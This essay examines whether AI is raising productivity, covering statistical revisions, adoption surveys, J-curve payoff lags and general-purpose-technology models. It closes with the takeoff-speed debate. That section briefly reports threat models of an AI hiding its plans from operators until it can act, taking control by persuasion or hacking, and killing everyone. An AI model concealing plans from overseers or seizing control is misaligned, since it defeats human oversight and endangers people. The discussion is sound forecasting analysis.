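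Removing 403,000 jobs from American payrolls of nearly 160 million raises output per worker by only about 0.25%. The earlier GDP figure turned out to be much too high. On February 20th, official statisticians put fourth-quarter growth at 1.4%, although a government shutdown was partly to blame. In an article that Mint republished, *The Economist* combined the new GDP data with total hours worked and estimated that productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025.

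On March 5th, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2%. By September the bureau had lowered the official figure to 2.1%, which is closer to *The Economist*'s estimate than to Brynjolfsson's and equal to the average rate since 1947.

Some of the disagreement may come from how people measure a year's growth. The 2.1% is the growth from the 2024 average to the 2025 average. In March, the estimate of growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8%, close to Brynjolfsson's figure, but the bureau later lowered that estimate too.

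| Growth in labour productivity | Earlier official figure | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.2% (March) | 2.1% (September) |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (March) | 2.5% (September) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% (March) | 1.6% (September) |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell so far because the bureau cut its estimate of output growth from 2.6% to 1.3%. Revisions of this size should make us wary of drawing conclusions from a single release. The economist Alex Imas had believed that AI's gains were not yet visible in the national statistics, but in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that he now saw signs of them because of a large upward revision in the newest data.

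The November 2026 release showed US worker productivity growing at a rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Economists had expected 2.8%, Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. According to The Tribune, output rose at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose at only 0.1%. But over the whole year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, slower than the 2.5% of the year before, even though firms were using more AI.

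### Why stronger labour productivity may not come from AI

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune. But the improvement began before many firms used generative AI. In the first quarter of 2024, output per hour was already 3.3% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2024, year-over-year growth has ranged from 2.0% to 2.9%.

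Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had small effects on national productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but they think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects eventually.

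*The Economist* suggests other causes of the productivity growth. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raises the national average even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. Output grew more than two percentage points faster than employment in 2025, but a gap of at least two points has occurred in nearly a third of years since 1950.

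Building a data centre also adds to GDP straight away, whether or not its customers later become more productive. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The estimate overstates their contribution, because he did not subtract the chips and other equipment that firms imported.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test of whether firms are getting more out of the labor and capital they have. TFP grew by 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. That averages 1.3% a year, about twice the 0.6% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives for 2007 to 2019. However, TFP fell by 1.1% in 2022, so some of the later growth was probably a recovery. Including 2022 lowers the average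 to 0.7%.

Even TFP can rise for reasons unrelated to technology. When demand is high, a factory may run its machines for longer and its staff may work harder, and the extra effort can appear as greater efficiency in ordinary statistics. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a version that adjusts for this. The Overshoot explains that the bank's economists remove the effects of hours worked, the capital stock, the quality of the workforce and the business cycle. Poleg charts averages of this series up to June 2026 in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* and finds no sustained acceleration since AI became widespread.

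Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, compare this measure with labour productivity from 2022 onwards. They find that workers have become more productive but that the economy has not yet made the broader gains that TFP should capture. They interpret this as a sign that workers have better tools, like Bob's trench-diggers with their excavator.

The same researchers are cautiously optimistic because the two measures also gave mixed signals early in the 1990s surge. That surge is only one example, though, and we would also need to know how often mixed signals were not followed by a surge. Fortune (2026) quotes their warning that people can usually tell only in hindsight whether a period of fast growth has begun.

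Brynjolfsson's formula also makes it hard to call this the harvest phase. Official figures exaggerate TFP growth only when spending on the new technology grows more slowly than the total capital stock. American business capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, while Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and will probably rise further. If hidden investment is growing along with this spending, official figures should still be understating TFP growth.

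He could fairly reply that most hidden investment happens at firms that use AI, so it needn't rise and fall with spending on data centres. But he would need evidence that many of those firms have finished most of their redesign, and surveys suggest that they have barely started.

### How much firms use AI

Surveys give very different figures for AI use because they ask different people about different things. The US Census Bureau now asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, finds that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. According to Gowder's summary of Allen's findings, more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. These figures give every firm equal weight regardless of size, and the share is much higher among large firms.

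Yotzov and colleagues found a much higher share from surveying senior executives. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that research teams, including some at central banks, asked the executives identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. For workers, *The Economist* cites surveys by Alex Bick and colleagues, who also estimated how many working hours involve generative AI.

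| What researchers measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI in any business function | End of 2025 | about 18% |
| Firms in four countries using AI, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| American workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| American working hours involving generative AI | Mid-2025 | 5.7% |

Working hours tell us the most about productivity, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user in most surveys. The share of hours rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. *The Economist* combined this increase with estimates of how much faster people work with AI. Reviews of studies in real workplaces put the gain at 15 to 30%:

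1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24 and 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48

So AI might have added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over a year. The article calls this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save to produce something equally valuable. Rinehart (2026) similarly testified to the US Senate that gains on individual tasks do not automatically become gains for the firm, and that the quality of work can fall when people rely on AI too much.

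If only half of the saved time leads to more output, the gain falls to between 0.12 and 0.24 points a year, which is well within the range of ordinary revisions to the official figures. AI could therefore be quite useful in the hours when people use it and still barely show up in the national figures.

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is consistent with this. If the one in ten firms that had noticed an effect on productivity gained 5% each and were of average size, the total gain would be 0.5% over three years, or less than 0.2% a year.

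A newer American survey appears more encouraging. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that executives see positive effects from AI and expect larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those executives perceived. Executives may be overestimating AI's benefits. The accounts may also miss some of them, since most of the gains seem to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

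Low use is the simplest explanation for the weak national figures, but it doesn't rule out the others, which may explain why firms use AI so little. Firms may have found that AI doesn't help much, or it may not help them until they redesign their work, in which case more licences alone would change little.

### Two forecasts from one formula

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years than they had seen in the last three. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Roughly half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. The predicted gain is a little under 0.5% a year, which would be useful but far below what American manufacturers achieved in the 1920s.

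Economists have made longer forecasts. The best-known pessimist is Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wrote in 2024 that, given what current AI models are meant to do, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", as Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports. His calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a result about how an improvement in one part of the economy affects the whole:

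**gain in TFP = (share of the economy's tasks that AI improves) × (average cost saving on those tasks)**

If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of the economy's tasks by 20%, for example, TFP rises by about 2%. Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers' work. About 19.9% of tasks seemed to be within AI's reach, and he assumed that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI had saved about 27% of labour costs. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, this meant a saving of about 14.4% overall:

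0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore rise by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula in 2024, with a wider range of published estimates as inputs. Their results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest figure is about the same as Acemoglu's, and their median is about ten times as high. When they assumed that AI would follow the pattern of electricity or computers, they got between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year.

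The economists disagree mainly about how much work firms will give to AI and how much they will save by doing so. A gain of 0.68 points a year comes to about 7% over ten years. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4%, AI would have to improve nearly half of all tasks in the economy to produce that gain, instead of his 4.6%. With twice the saving, about a quarter of tasks would be enough.

Acemoglu's figure of 23% looks particularly uncertain. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often using a machine to inspect something would be cheaper than paying a person. A language model costs a firm much less to set up than a custom vision system, and the share of tasks that are profitable to automate should also rise as AI gets cheaper.

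The figures on working hours are another reason to think Acemoglu's estimate may be too low. By mid-2025, people were already using generative AI in 5.7% of working hours. If they worked 15 to 30% faster in those hours, and labour earns a little over half of income, TFP would have risen by about 0.5 to 0.9%. That is about as much as he expected in ten years. We can't yet tell from the national figures whether his forecast was too low or much of the time people save at work does not lead to more output.

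Neither forecast properly accounts for workflow redesign. In most of the experiments behind the 27%, people were given an AI tool but the rest of their work stayed the same, so the results could miss the gain from redesign, as a test of the AI alone would at Fernhill Loans. The formula's answer may also be too high if faster work on one task only creates a queue at the next. Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity includes the benefits of redesign, but only by assuming that firms will redesign their work as successfully for AI as they did for electricity.

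### Whether weak figures can count against the J-curve

People who believe in hidden investment expect productivity figures to be weak at first. They can explain a later improvement as the start of the harvest phase, and continued weakness as an investment phase that is taking longer than expected. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it gives us no reason to expect either one.

The J-curve formula is mostly bookkeeping, so it is not really in doubt. But the claim that firms are building a lot of hidden assets around AI, and that those assets will pay off, could be false. We can test it by estimating how much hidden investment it would take to explain the weak productivity figures.

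Suppose true TFP growth in 2025 was 1.5%, the same as in 2024, and hidden investment is the reason the official figure was only 0.8%. Leaving aside the smaller correction for capital, hidden investment must have grown by about 0.7% of output in one year. Workers receive about 53% of output as pay. If firms built the assets entirely with their employees' time, the extra time needed would be:

0.7 ÷ 53 = 0.013, or 1.3% of working hours

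In a 40-hour week, that is about half an hour for every employee, on top of the time they already spent on redesign and training. To hold growth down by the same amount in 2026, firms would have to add another half hour. This seems like a lot when most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but it is possible. A smaller amount of hidden investment could still explain part of the slowdown.

Researchers could learn more by following early adopters over several years. If hidden investment is the main explanation, firms that redesigned their work early should have weak measured results at first and then pull ahead of similar firms that only bought the tool. If the redesigned firms are still no better off after several years of heavy use, it is more likely that AI's effects are small. If heavy users gain straight away without redesigning much, the national figures are weak mainly because too few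 firms use AI heavily.

Comparing industries could provide another test. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives expected especially large gains in finance and highly skilled services, so those industries should improve before others that use less AI. The national surge of the 1990s also came largely from particular industries, with much of it in retail, where firms used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

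Measuring AI use before the results is important, however. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares AI use across American states and industries in 2025 and 2026 with their economic performance from 2016 to 2024. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so a link between the two could mean that industries already doing well were quicker to adopt AI. A better test would measure AI use now and compare it with growth over the next few years, allowing for each industry's earlier growth.

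Asking firms how many hours their staff spend writing new procedures, cleaning up data, training colleagues and testing AI systems would be the most direct way to measure hidden investment. It would avoid the problems of inferring hidden assets from share prices. The Census Bureau already surveys businesses every two weeks and could add a question about these hours. If the total were small, or if the firms that spent the most time did no better afterwards, hidden investment would not explain much of the weakness in the national figures.

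## When a delay turns smooth progress into a jump

If hidden investment explains the weak productivity figures, growth should speed up later. But a long delay doesn't by itself make the gain sudden. If every improvement in AI took exactly eight years to raise output, then output would follow the same path as the technology, eight years behind.

Call the amount AI would add to output if firms had already made all the complementary investments it needs its potential value. Its realised value is the amount it adds today. With a payoff lag of L years:

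**realised value in year t = potential value in year t − L**

With a constant lag of eight years, if potential value grows by 40% every year, realised value does too. Firms get only about a fifteenth of what AI could add, because 1.4⁸ is about 14.8, but that fraction stays the same from year to year. If a breakthrough doubled potential value overnight, realised value would double overnight eight years later, and the cause would be the breakthrough rather than the delay.

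Real firms have different lags, which spreads the gains from even a breakthrough over time. Suppose a new AI system could raise any firm's output by 20%. If every firm took five years to redesign its work, national output would rise by 20% in the fifth year. If firms producing a tenth of national output took one year, firms producing another tenth took two, and so on up to ten years, national output would rise each year by 2% of its original level.

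Adoption is rarely that even. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, uses an equation from the study of epidemics to describe how a general-purpose technology spreads across industries:

**rise in the share of industries using it, per year = δ × (share using it) × (share not using it)**

The number δ sets the speed of adoption. Adoption accelerates as there are more users to copy, then slows when few industries are left to adopt, so it follows an S-shaped curve. Zvi Griliches found this shape in 1957 when he studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn.

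If δ is 0.4, the share of industries using the technology takes six years to rise from 1% to 10%, and another eleven to reach 90%. If adopting the technology raises an industry's output by 20%, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth when 1% of industries use it. That contribution gradually rises to about 2 points when half of industries use it, more than eleven years later.

### A lag that shrinks

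The result changes if the lag changes. Suppose potential value still grows by 40% a year, but over three years the payoff lag falls from eight years to two. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

Firms initially get the value of eight-year-old technology, and three years later they get the value of two-year-old technology. The technology they benefit from has therefore advanced by nine years, three from the passage of time and six from the shorter lag. Realised value rises about 21-fold (1.4⁹), whereas with a constant lag it would have risen 2.7-fold (1.4³).

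The table sets realised value in year 0 to 100.

| Year | Payoff lag | Potential value | Realised value | Growth of realised value since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 1,476 | 100 | 40% |
| 1 | 6 years | 2,066 | 274 | 174% |
| 2 | 4 years | 2,893 | 753 | 174% |
| 3 | 2 years | 4,050 | 2,066 | 174% |
| 4 | 2 years | 5,669 | 2,893 | 40% |

The technology improves at the same rate throughout, but the annual growth of realised value rises from 40% to 174% for three years and then returns to 40%. In each of those three years the lag falls by two years, so firms gain three years' worth of progress and realised value is multiplied by 1.4³, or about 2.74.

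Such a burst has to end, because a lag can't fall below zero. Even if firms could benefit from each improvement immediately, they would only close the fifteen-fold gap between potential and realised value that existed at the start. The lag also has to fall quickly for most people to call the result a jump. If the same six-year fall took thirty years, realised value would grow by about 50% a year instead of 40%.

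A shrinking lag also has less effect on a technology that improves slowly. If potential value grew by 3% a year, nine years of progress would raise realised value by 30%, compared with 9% under a constant lag.

The effect on the whole economy depends on how much AI adds to output at the start. If it adds 0.1%, a 21-fold rise brings its contribution to about 2% of the original level of output. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would be welcome but not revolutionary. If AI adds 1% at the start, the same rise brings its contribution to about 21%.

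The example also assumes that firms can move straight from old to much newer technology. If each year's AI needed its own workflow redesign, firms would have to complete nine years' worth of redesigns in three years, so the lag could shrink this fast only if they became three times as quick at redesigning their work. We would need evidence to know whether AI is actually shortening its own lag.

Lags can also get longer. If the lag grew by a year every year, realised value would stop growing even though the technology kept improving. This could happen if firms kept putting off their redesigns.

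### Waiting for a better system

A firm may have good reason to delay a redesign that would pay for itself if technology stopped changing. Suppose a freight company can redesign its dispatch office around today's AI for $10 million and earn an extra $3 million a year. It would normally recover the cost in three years and four months. But the company expects that in two years a much better system will require a different workflow and make the first redesign obsolete. The redesign would earn only $6 million by then, a loss of $4 million, so the company does better to wait even though today's AI works.

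The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that economists had neglected how such expectations affect when firms adopt new technology. In *On technological expectations* (1983), a reprint of his article, he points out that behaviour that looks irrational if we assume people expect no change can make sense once we know what they do expect. For example, a manager who refuses to install a useful machine may think a better one is coming.

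Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, built a model of firms that expect the best current technology to improve, then tested it on data. He found support for Rosenberg's claim that expectations about "the timing and significance of future improvements" strongly influence buyers. His results don't show how much national output is lost while firms wait.

Faster progress can therefore delay adoption. If the freight company expected the better system in one year instead of two, the redesign would lose $7 million instead of $4 million. Government research subsidies could speed up invention but also cause firms to wait longer before using existing inventions.

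The decision depends on how much the redesign earns and how much of it the company can reuse. Suppose the next redesign will also cost $10 million, and any part of the first one that still works will save the company that share of the cost. Then:

**gain from redesigning now = (annual return × years of use) + (cost × share that carries over) − cost**

The table gives the gain in millions of dollars if the first redesign lasts two years.

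| Annual return | Nothing carries over | 20% carries over | 40% carries over | 60% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $4 million | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $5 million | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $6 million | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

At a return of $3 million a year, the company should redesign now if more than 40% of the work will carry over to a new system. If nothing carries over, the return has to exceed $5 million a year to justify redesigning now. Well-organised records and clear rules about who can approve a delivery would probably remain useful with a new system, but software written to connect one particular AI model to the company's database might not.

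These figures leave out some costs of waiting. Competitors may take the company's customers, and its staff won't gain experience that could make the next redesign cheaper.

Waiting can turn steady improvement into a jump. Suppose nothing carries over from one redesign to the next, each redesign still lasts two years, and each year a redesign around the newest AI would earn 40% more than the year before. The freight company could earn an extra $3 million a year by redesigning now, $4.2 million by redesigning next year, or $5.9 million by redesigning the year after. The first two options would lose money and the last would make a profit, so the company waits, and its extra earnings then jump from nothing to $5.9 million a year. Its lag grows while it waits and falls sharply when it moves to the newest system.

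If all companies faced these numbers, they would all redesign in the same year and the whole economy would jump. In practice their returns differ. A company that could already earn slightly more than $5 million a year would redesign immediately, while one that could earn only $1 million would wait almost five years for its return to grow enough.

But these differences spread adoption over less time when the technology improves faster. If returns doubled every year, the second company would redesign a little over two years after the first. Faster improvement might also make each redesign obsolete sooner, raising the return companies need. That would delay both companies without changing the gap between them.

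But waiting doesn't guarantee a later surge. If new systems kept making old redesigns obsolete and the return never reached $5 million, the freight company would never redesign.

### Complements that have to accumulate first

Firms may also have to wait because the products they need to use a new technology don't exist yet. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built an influential model of this problem, which they describe in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). It works as follows:

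1. A new general-purpose technology arrives, but the complements that firms developed for the old one don't fit it.
2. Firms keep producing with the old technology while some workers leave production to develop new complements. Output grows slowly or falls.
3. Once there are enough complements, firms switch to the new technology. Output grows strongly while researchers keep developing more complements.
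4. Another general-purpose technology arrives, and the cycle starts again.

Machine tools designed for belts and pulleys are an example of complements that didn't fit a new technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the model as particularly relevant to the productivity J-curve because it produces alternating periods of investment and harvest.

In the simplest version, one complement is enough to cause a jump. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who each make one unit with the old technology and could make 1.5 with the new one once its complement exists. If ten of them leave to develop the complement, output falls from 100 to 90. When they succeed, they return to production and everyone uses the new technology, so output jumps to 150. This 67% increase is larger than the 50% gain in each worker's productivity because the ten researchers are also making goods again.

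The jump is this sharp because one discovery delivers the entire gain. Suppose instead that one complement arrives each year and adds 10 to the new technology's output, which is 60 without any complements. The old technology still produces 100. For simplicity, the next table ignores the workers who develop the complements.

| Complements available | Output possible with the new technology | Actual output if switching is free | Actual output if firms wait for a gain of 30 |
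|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 7 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 8 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

If switching costs nothing, firms switch as soon as the new technology is slightly better, and output starts growing without a jump. If switching is so expensive that firms wait for a gain of 30, output jumps from 100 to 130 in a year. Output would also jump if the new technology were useless until the last complement arrived. So a need for complements can explain why growth starts late, but it isn't enough to explain a sudden rise in the level of output without another factor, such as an expensive redesign.

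Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, criticise other assumptions in the early models. The models assume that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, so the whole economy rises and falls with it. They also assume that everyone recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its entire life, but nobody could have known in 1950 how important computers would become. Bekar and colleagues argue that economists designed these models to produce a slowdown followed by a surge, so that result is not evidence that real economies behave the same way.

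Two of these critics, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey, published a different model in 2011, in which several general-purpose technologies exist at once, they spread slowly, and nobody can foresee how productive each one will be. In repeated simulations, the arrival of a new technology had no consistent link with a slowdown or a surge. Usually one technology was taking off while another was still getting established, so their effects cancelled out in the national totals. A surge could still happen if several technologies matured together or if one was unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

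This result also depends partly on the modellers' assumptions, since the effects of many overlapping technologies in a model can cancel out. But the history is mixed too. According to Bekar and colleagues, railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology had no clear pattern of slowdown and surge. They also report a 2010 study in which productivity surged in industries closely connected with information technology but slowed in those that relied on older mass-production methods. Someone who looked only at the national average could miss both changes.

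In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1998), Helpman and Trajtenberg themselves relaxed the assumption that everyone switches together. They let industries differ and found that each adoption set off its own two-phase cycle, and that sustained growth came at the end of the sequence. They applied this to the transistor. According to Petsas's summary of their evidence, hearing-aid makers adopted it first, followed by the radio, computer, car and telecommunications industries.

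Firms within an industry also differ. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* reports that economists who study adoption have emphasised differences in the cost of co-invention, the work of adapting a firm's own products and procedures to a new technology. A lender with simple loans and tidy records might redesign its work in months, while a hospital might need years.

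National output therefore jumps only if many firms and industries switch at about the same time. This could happen if they all lack the same complement and it becomes available to them together. For example, many American manufacturers gained access to cheap electricity from central power stations within a few years, which may be one reason so many industries contributed to the surge of the 1920s.

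A gradual spread across industries doesn't rule out an early slowdown either. In Petsas's model, industries adopt the technology along an S-curve, yet consumption per person still falls during the transition because more workers go into research. Petsas also found that the cycles in the earlier models get shorter as the population grows and eventually disappear, so we can't use those models to estimate how long a real economy would have to wait for a technology to pay off.

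### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People can mean different things when they call the economic impact of a technology abrupt:

- True output may jump, so that people suddenly have many more goods and services or firms suddenly build many more useful assets.
- Measured output may jump because statisticians missed some of what firms were producing earlier.
- People may be surprised by a change that had been building steadily, because they were not watching the technology.

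True output can jump if the lag shrinks or if many firms stop waiting at the same time. If most freight companies redesigned their dispatch offices in one year, parcels would arrive sooner, whatever the official figures showed.

The economy of 100 workers shows how a measured jump can be larger than the true one. Output of ordinary goods rises from 90 to 150, or 67%. But the ten researchers were building something valuable before the switch. If their work was worth 10 units a year, true output stayed at 100 during those years, and the true jump was 50%. Official figures record only some of this work, so they would show a jump somewhere in between. This is one way they overstate growth in the harvest phase.

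Steady growth in AI's contribution can surprise people even without a jump or a change in the lag. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to national output and its contribution grows by 40% a year. After seven years it adds about 1%, and after fourteen years about 11%. Over the first seven years, it raises annual growth by an average of less than 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could easily hide. Over the next seven, it raises annual growth by an average of about 1.4 points. Someone who followed only national output might think AI had suddenly started working, although its contribution had grown by 40% a year throughout.

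Watching only the technology can cause the opposite mistake. In year 0 of the shrinking-lag example, AI could add almost fifteen times as much value as it does. Someone who knew this but ignored the lag would expect that gain immediately and be disappointed. Someone who extended the past growth of realised value would expect it to reach 274 by year 3, when it actually reaches 2,066. To predict the jump to 2,066, a forecaster would have to know both AI's potential value and how quickly firms were shortening the lag.

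## The dispute over whether useful AI will transform the economy first

People who forecast the arrival of very powerful AI disagree about payoff lags too, though they rarely use the term. Some expect useful but limited AI to speed up economic growth for years beforehand, while others think growth could look ordinary until very powerful AI exists.

### Christiano's forecast and the doubling test

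The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for early growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. He claimed that this weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on growth and military strength. For example, it might make the economy grow by 50% a year rather than 100%. He expected years to pass between the two stages, so incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

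Christiano called this a slow takeoff and proposed a test for it. In a slow takeoff, world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Similarly, it would double over eight years before it doubled over two.

"Slow" is relative here, because world output has to grow by 19% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. The word "complete" means that the four-year period can't overlap with the one-year period. If they could overlap, the forecast would be trivially true, since when output doubles in one year, it will normally also have at least doubled over the four years that include that year.

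The next table applies both versions of the test to three invented paths. In each case, output grew by 3% a year before the first year shown.

| Path | Annual growth over ten years (%) | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling? | Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 23, 32, 50, 100 | yes | yes |
| Late burst | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 45, 45, 100 | yes | no |
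| Sudden | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 100 | no | no |

On the late-burst path, growth jumps abruptly from 3% to 45% in a year. The path still counts as a slow takeoff under the four-year test, because two years of 45% growth double output before the final year. Only the eight-year version of the test doesn't classify it as slow. Evidence of an abrupt economic change is therefore not always evidence of a fast takeoff, or vice versa.

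Christiano chose output as his test because he expected incredibly powerful AI to make it grow much faster, whatever else the AI did. A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* quotes him calling growth a good "barometer" for other effects, including large military advantages. Using output also avoids arguments about which AI system is the first to count as intelligent enough.

Errors in the statistics would make little difference to a test this demanding. Suppose true output doubled in four years, from 100 to 200, while unmeasured investment rose from nothing to a fifth of the total. Measured output would still reach 160, growing more than 12% a year, so the measurement J-curve can't hide a change that large. A delay would make Christiano's forecast wrong only if it slowed the growth of true output.

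Christiano's forecast still allowed about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten.

### Why Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay in September 2021. It appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), together with a later conversation between them. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to grow by about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of rapid growth beforehand.

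Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have a proportional effect. DeepMind's first AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the environment.

A small improvement could also change what an AI chooses to do. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it, but it may act on them once it can hide them all. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI able to redesign itself might improve greatly before its developers had done much with the earlier version.

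Some of his reasons were economic. He thought regulators would keep many useful systems off the market. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would help little. World output also tends to return to its trend after a shock, but an AI that could build its own advanced factories would not be subject to the forces that cause this.

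Yudkowsky's argument rests mainly on the possibility that a small change in design could produce a far more general AI system. Most of it would be unaffected if partial AI (AI that still needs people and redesigned work around it) earned money from the day a firm bought it. Regulatory delay resembles the payoff lag in a J-curve, but his is not a J-curve argument because he doesn't claim that firms are building hidden assets that will pay off later.

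Christiano had already tried to answer the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it's not surprising that this ability appeared suddenly in humans. But developers deliberately try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small design change can unlock many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

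This disagreement is about how the technology works, and productivity figures can't settle it. Weak growth from today's AI is consistent with Yudkowsky's account, but also with a long delay before AI raises productivity, or with AI never becoming very powerful.

### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who worked on this question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks Christiano chose the wrong measure. He argued that the important date for people trying to prevent a disaster is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before or after growth speeds up.

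He argues that a great many firms have to start using AI before it noticeably raises world output. A dangerous AI could take control just by overcoming its opponents, which might take much less time. The two events may also require different abilities. An AI that is very good at persuasion or hacking could threaten a government before any AI could run a warehouse.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one shows at most that power can shift before growth does.

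He also described two ways the doubling test could mislead people. In one, new AI takes several years to deploy widely enough to affect growth. The technology improves gradually, AI companies make large profits and many people become alarmed. But by the time firms have deployed the earlier inventions, far better ones exist, and growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. Christiano's test would count this as a fast takeoff even though people had plenty of warning.

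In the other scenario, a government quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to take control. Growth then rises slowly as costs fall, so the world meets the criterion for a slow takeoff even though AI became dangerous suddenly.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. If so, they could sell each generation for months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo's deployment-lag argument requires the better generation to arrive before companies have had that long to sell the previous one.

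### Aschenbrenner's argument about integration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument closest to the J-curve in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that firms need to do a great deal of work to get value from intermediate models, including changing their procedures and building software around the models. AI that can act as a remote worker may arrive before they finish. It would be much easier to use, so the economic value of AI could then jump. Aschenbrenner presented this as plausible rather than certain.

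Leopold Aschenbrenner used "drop-in remote worker" to mean an AI that a firm could treat like an employee working from home. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on an interview with him, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, firms need a lot of time to fit a model like GPT-4 into their work, whereas a drop-in worker would deal with them much as a person does. Aschenbrenner also expected the new systems to overwhelm companies that sell products built around existing models.

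Aschenbrenner's account of technical progress adds another reason to expect a jump. He used "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or turning a chatbot into an agent. In the opening of his essay, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, he wrote that such changes bring "step-changes in usefulness", so a model's usefulness might rise in steps even if its underlying ability grows smoothly. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

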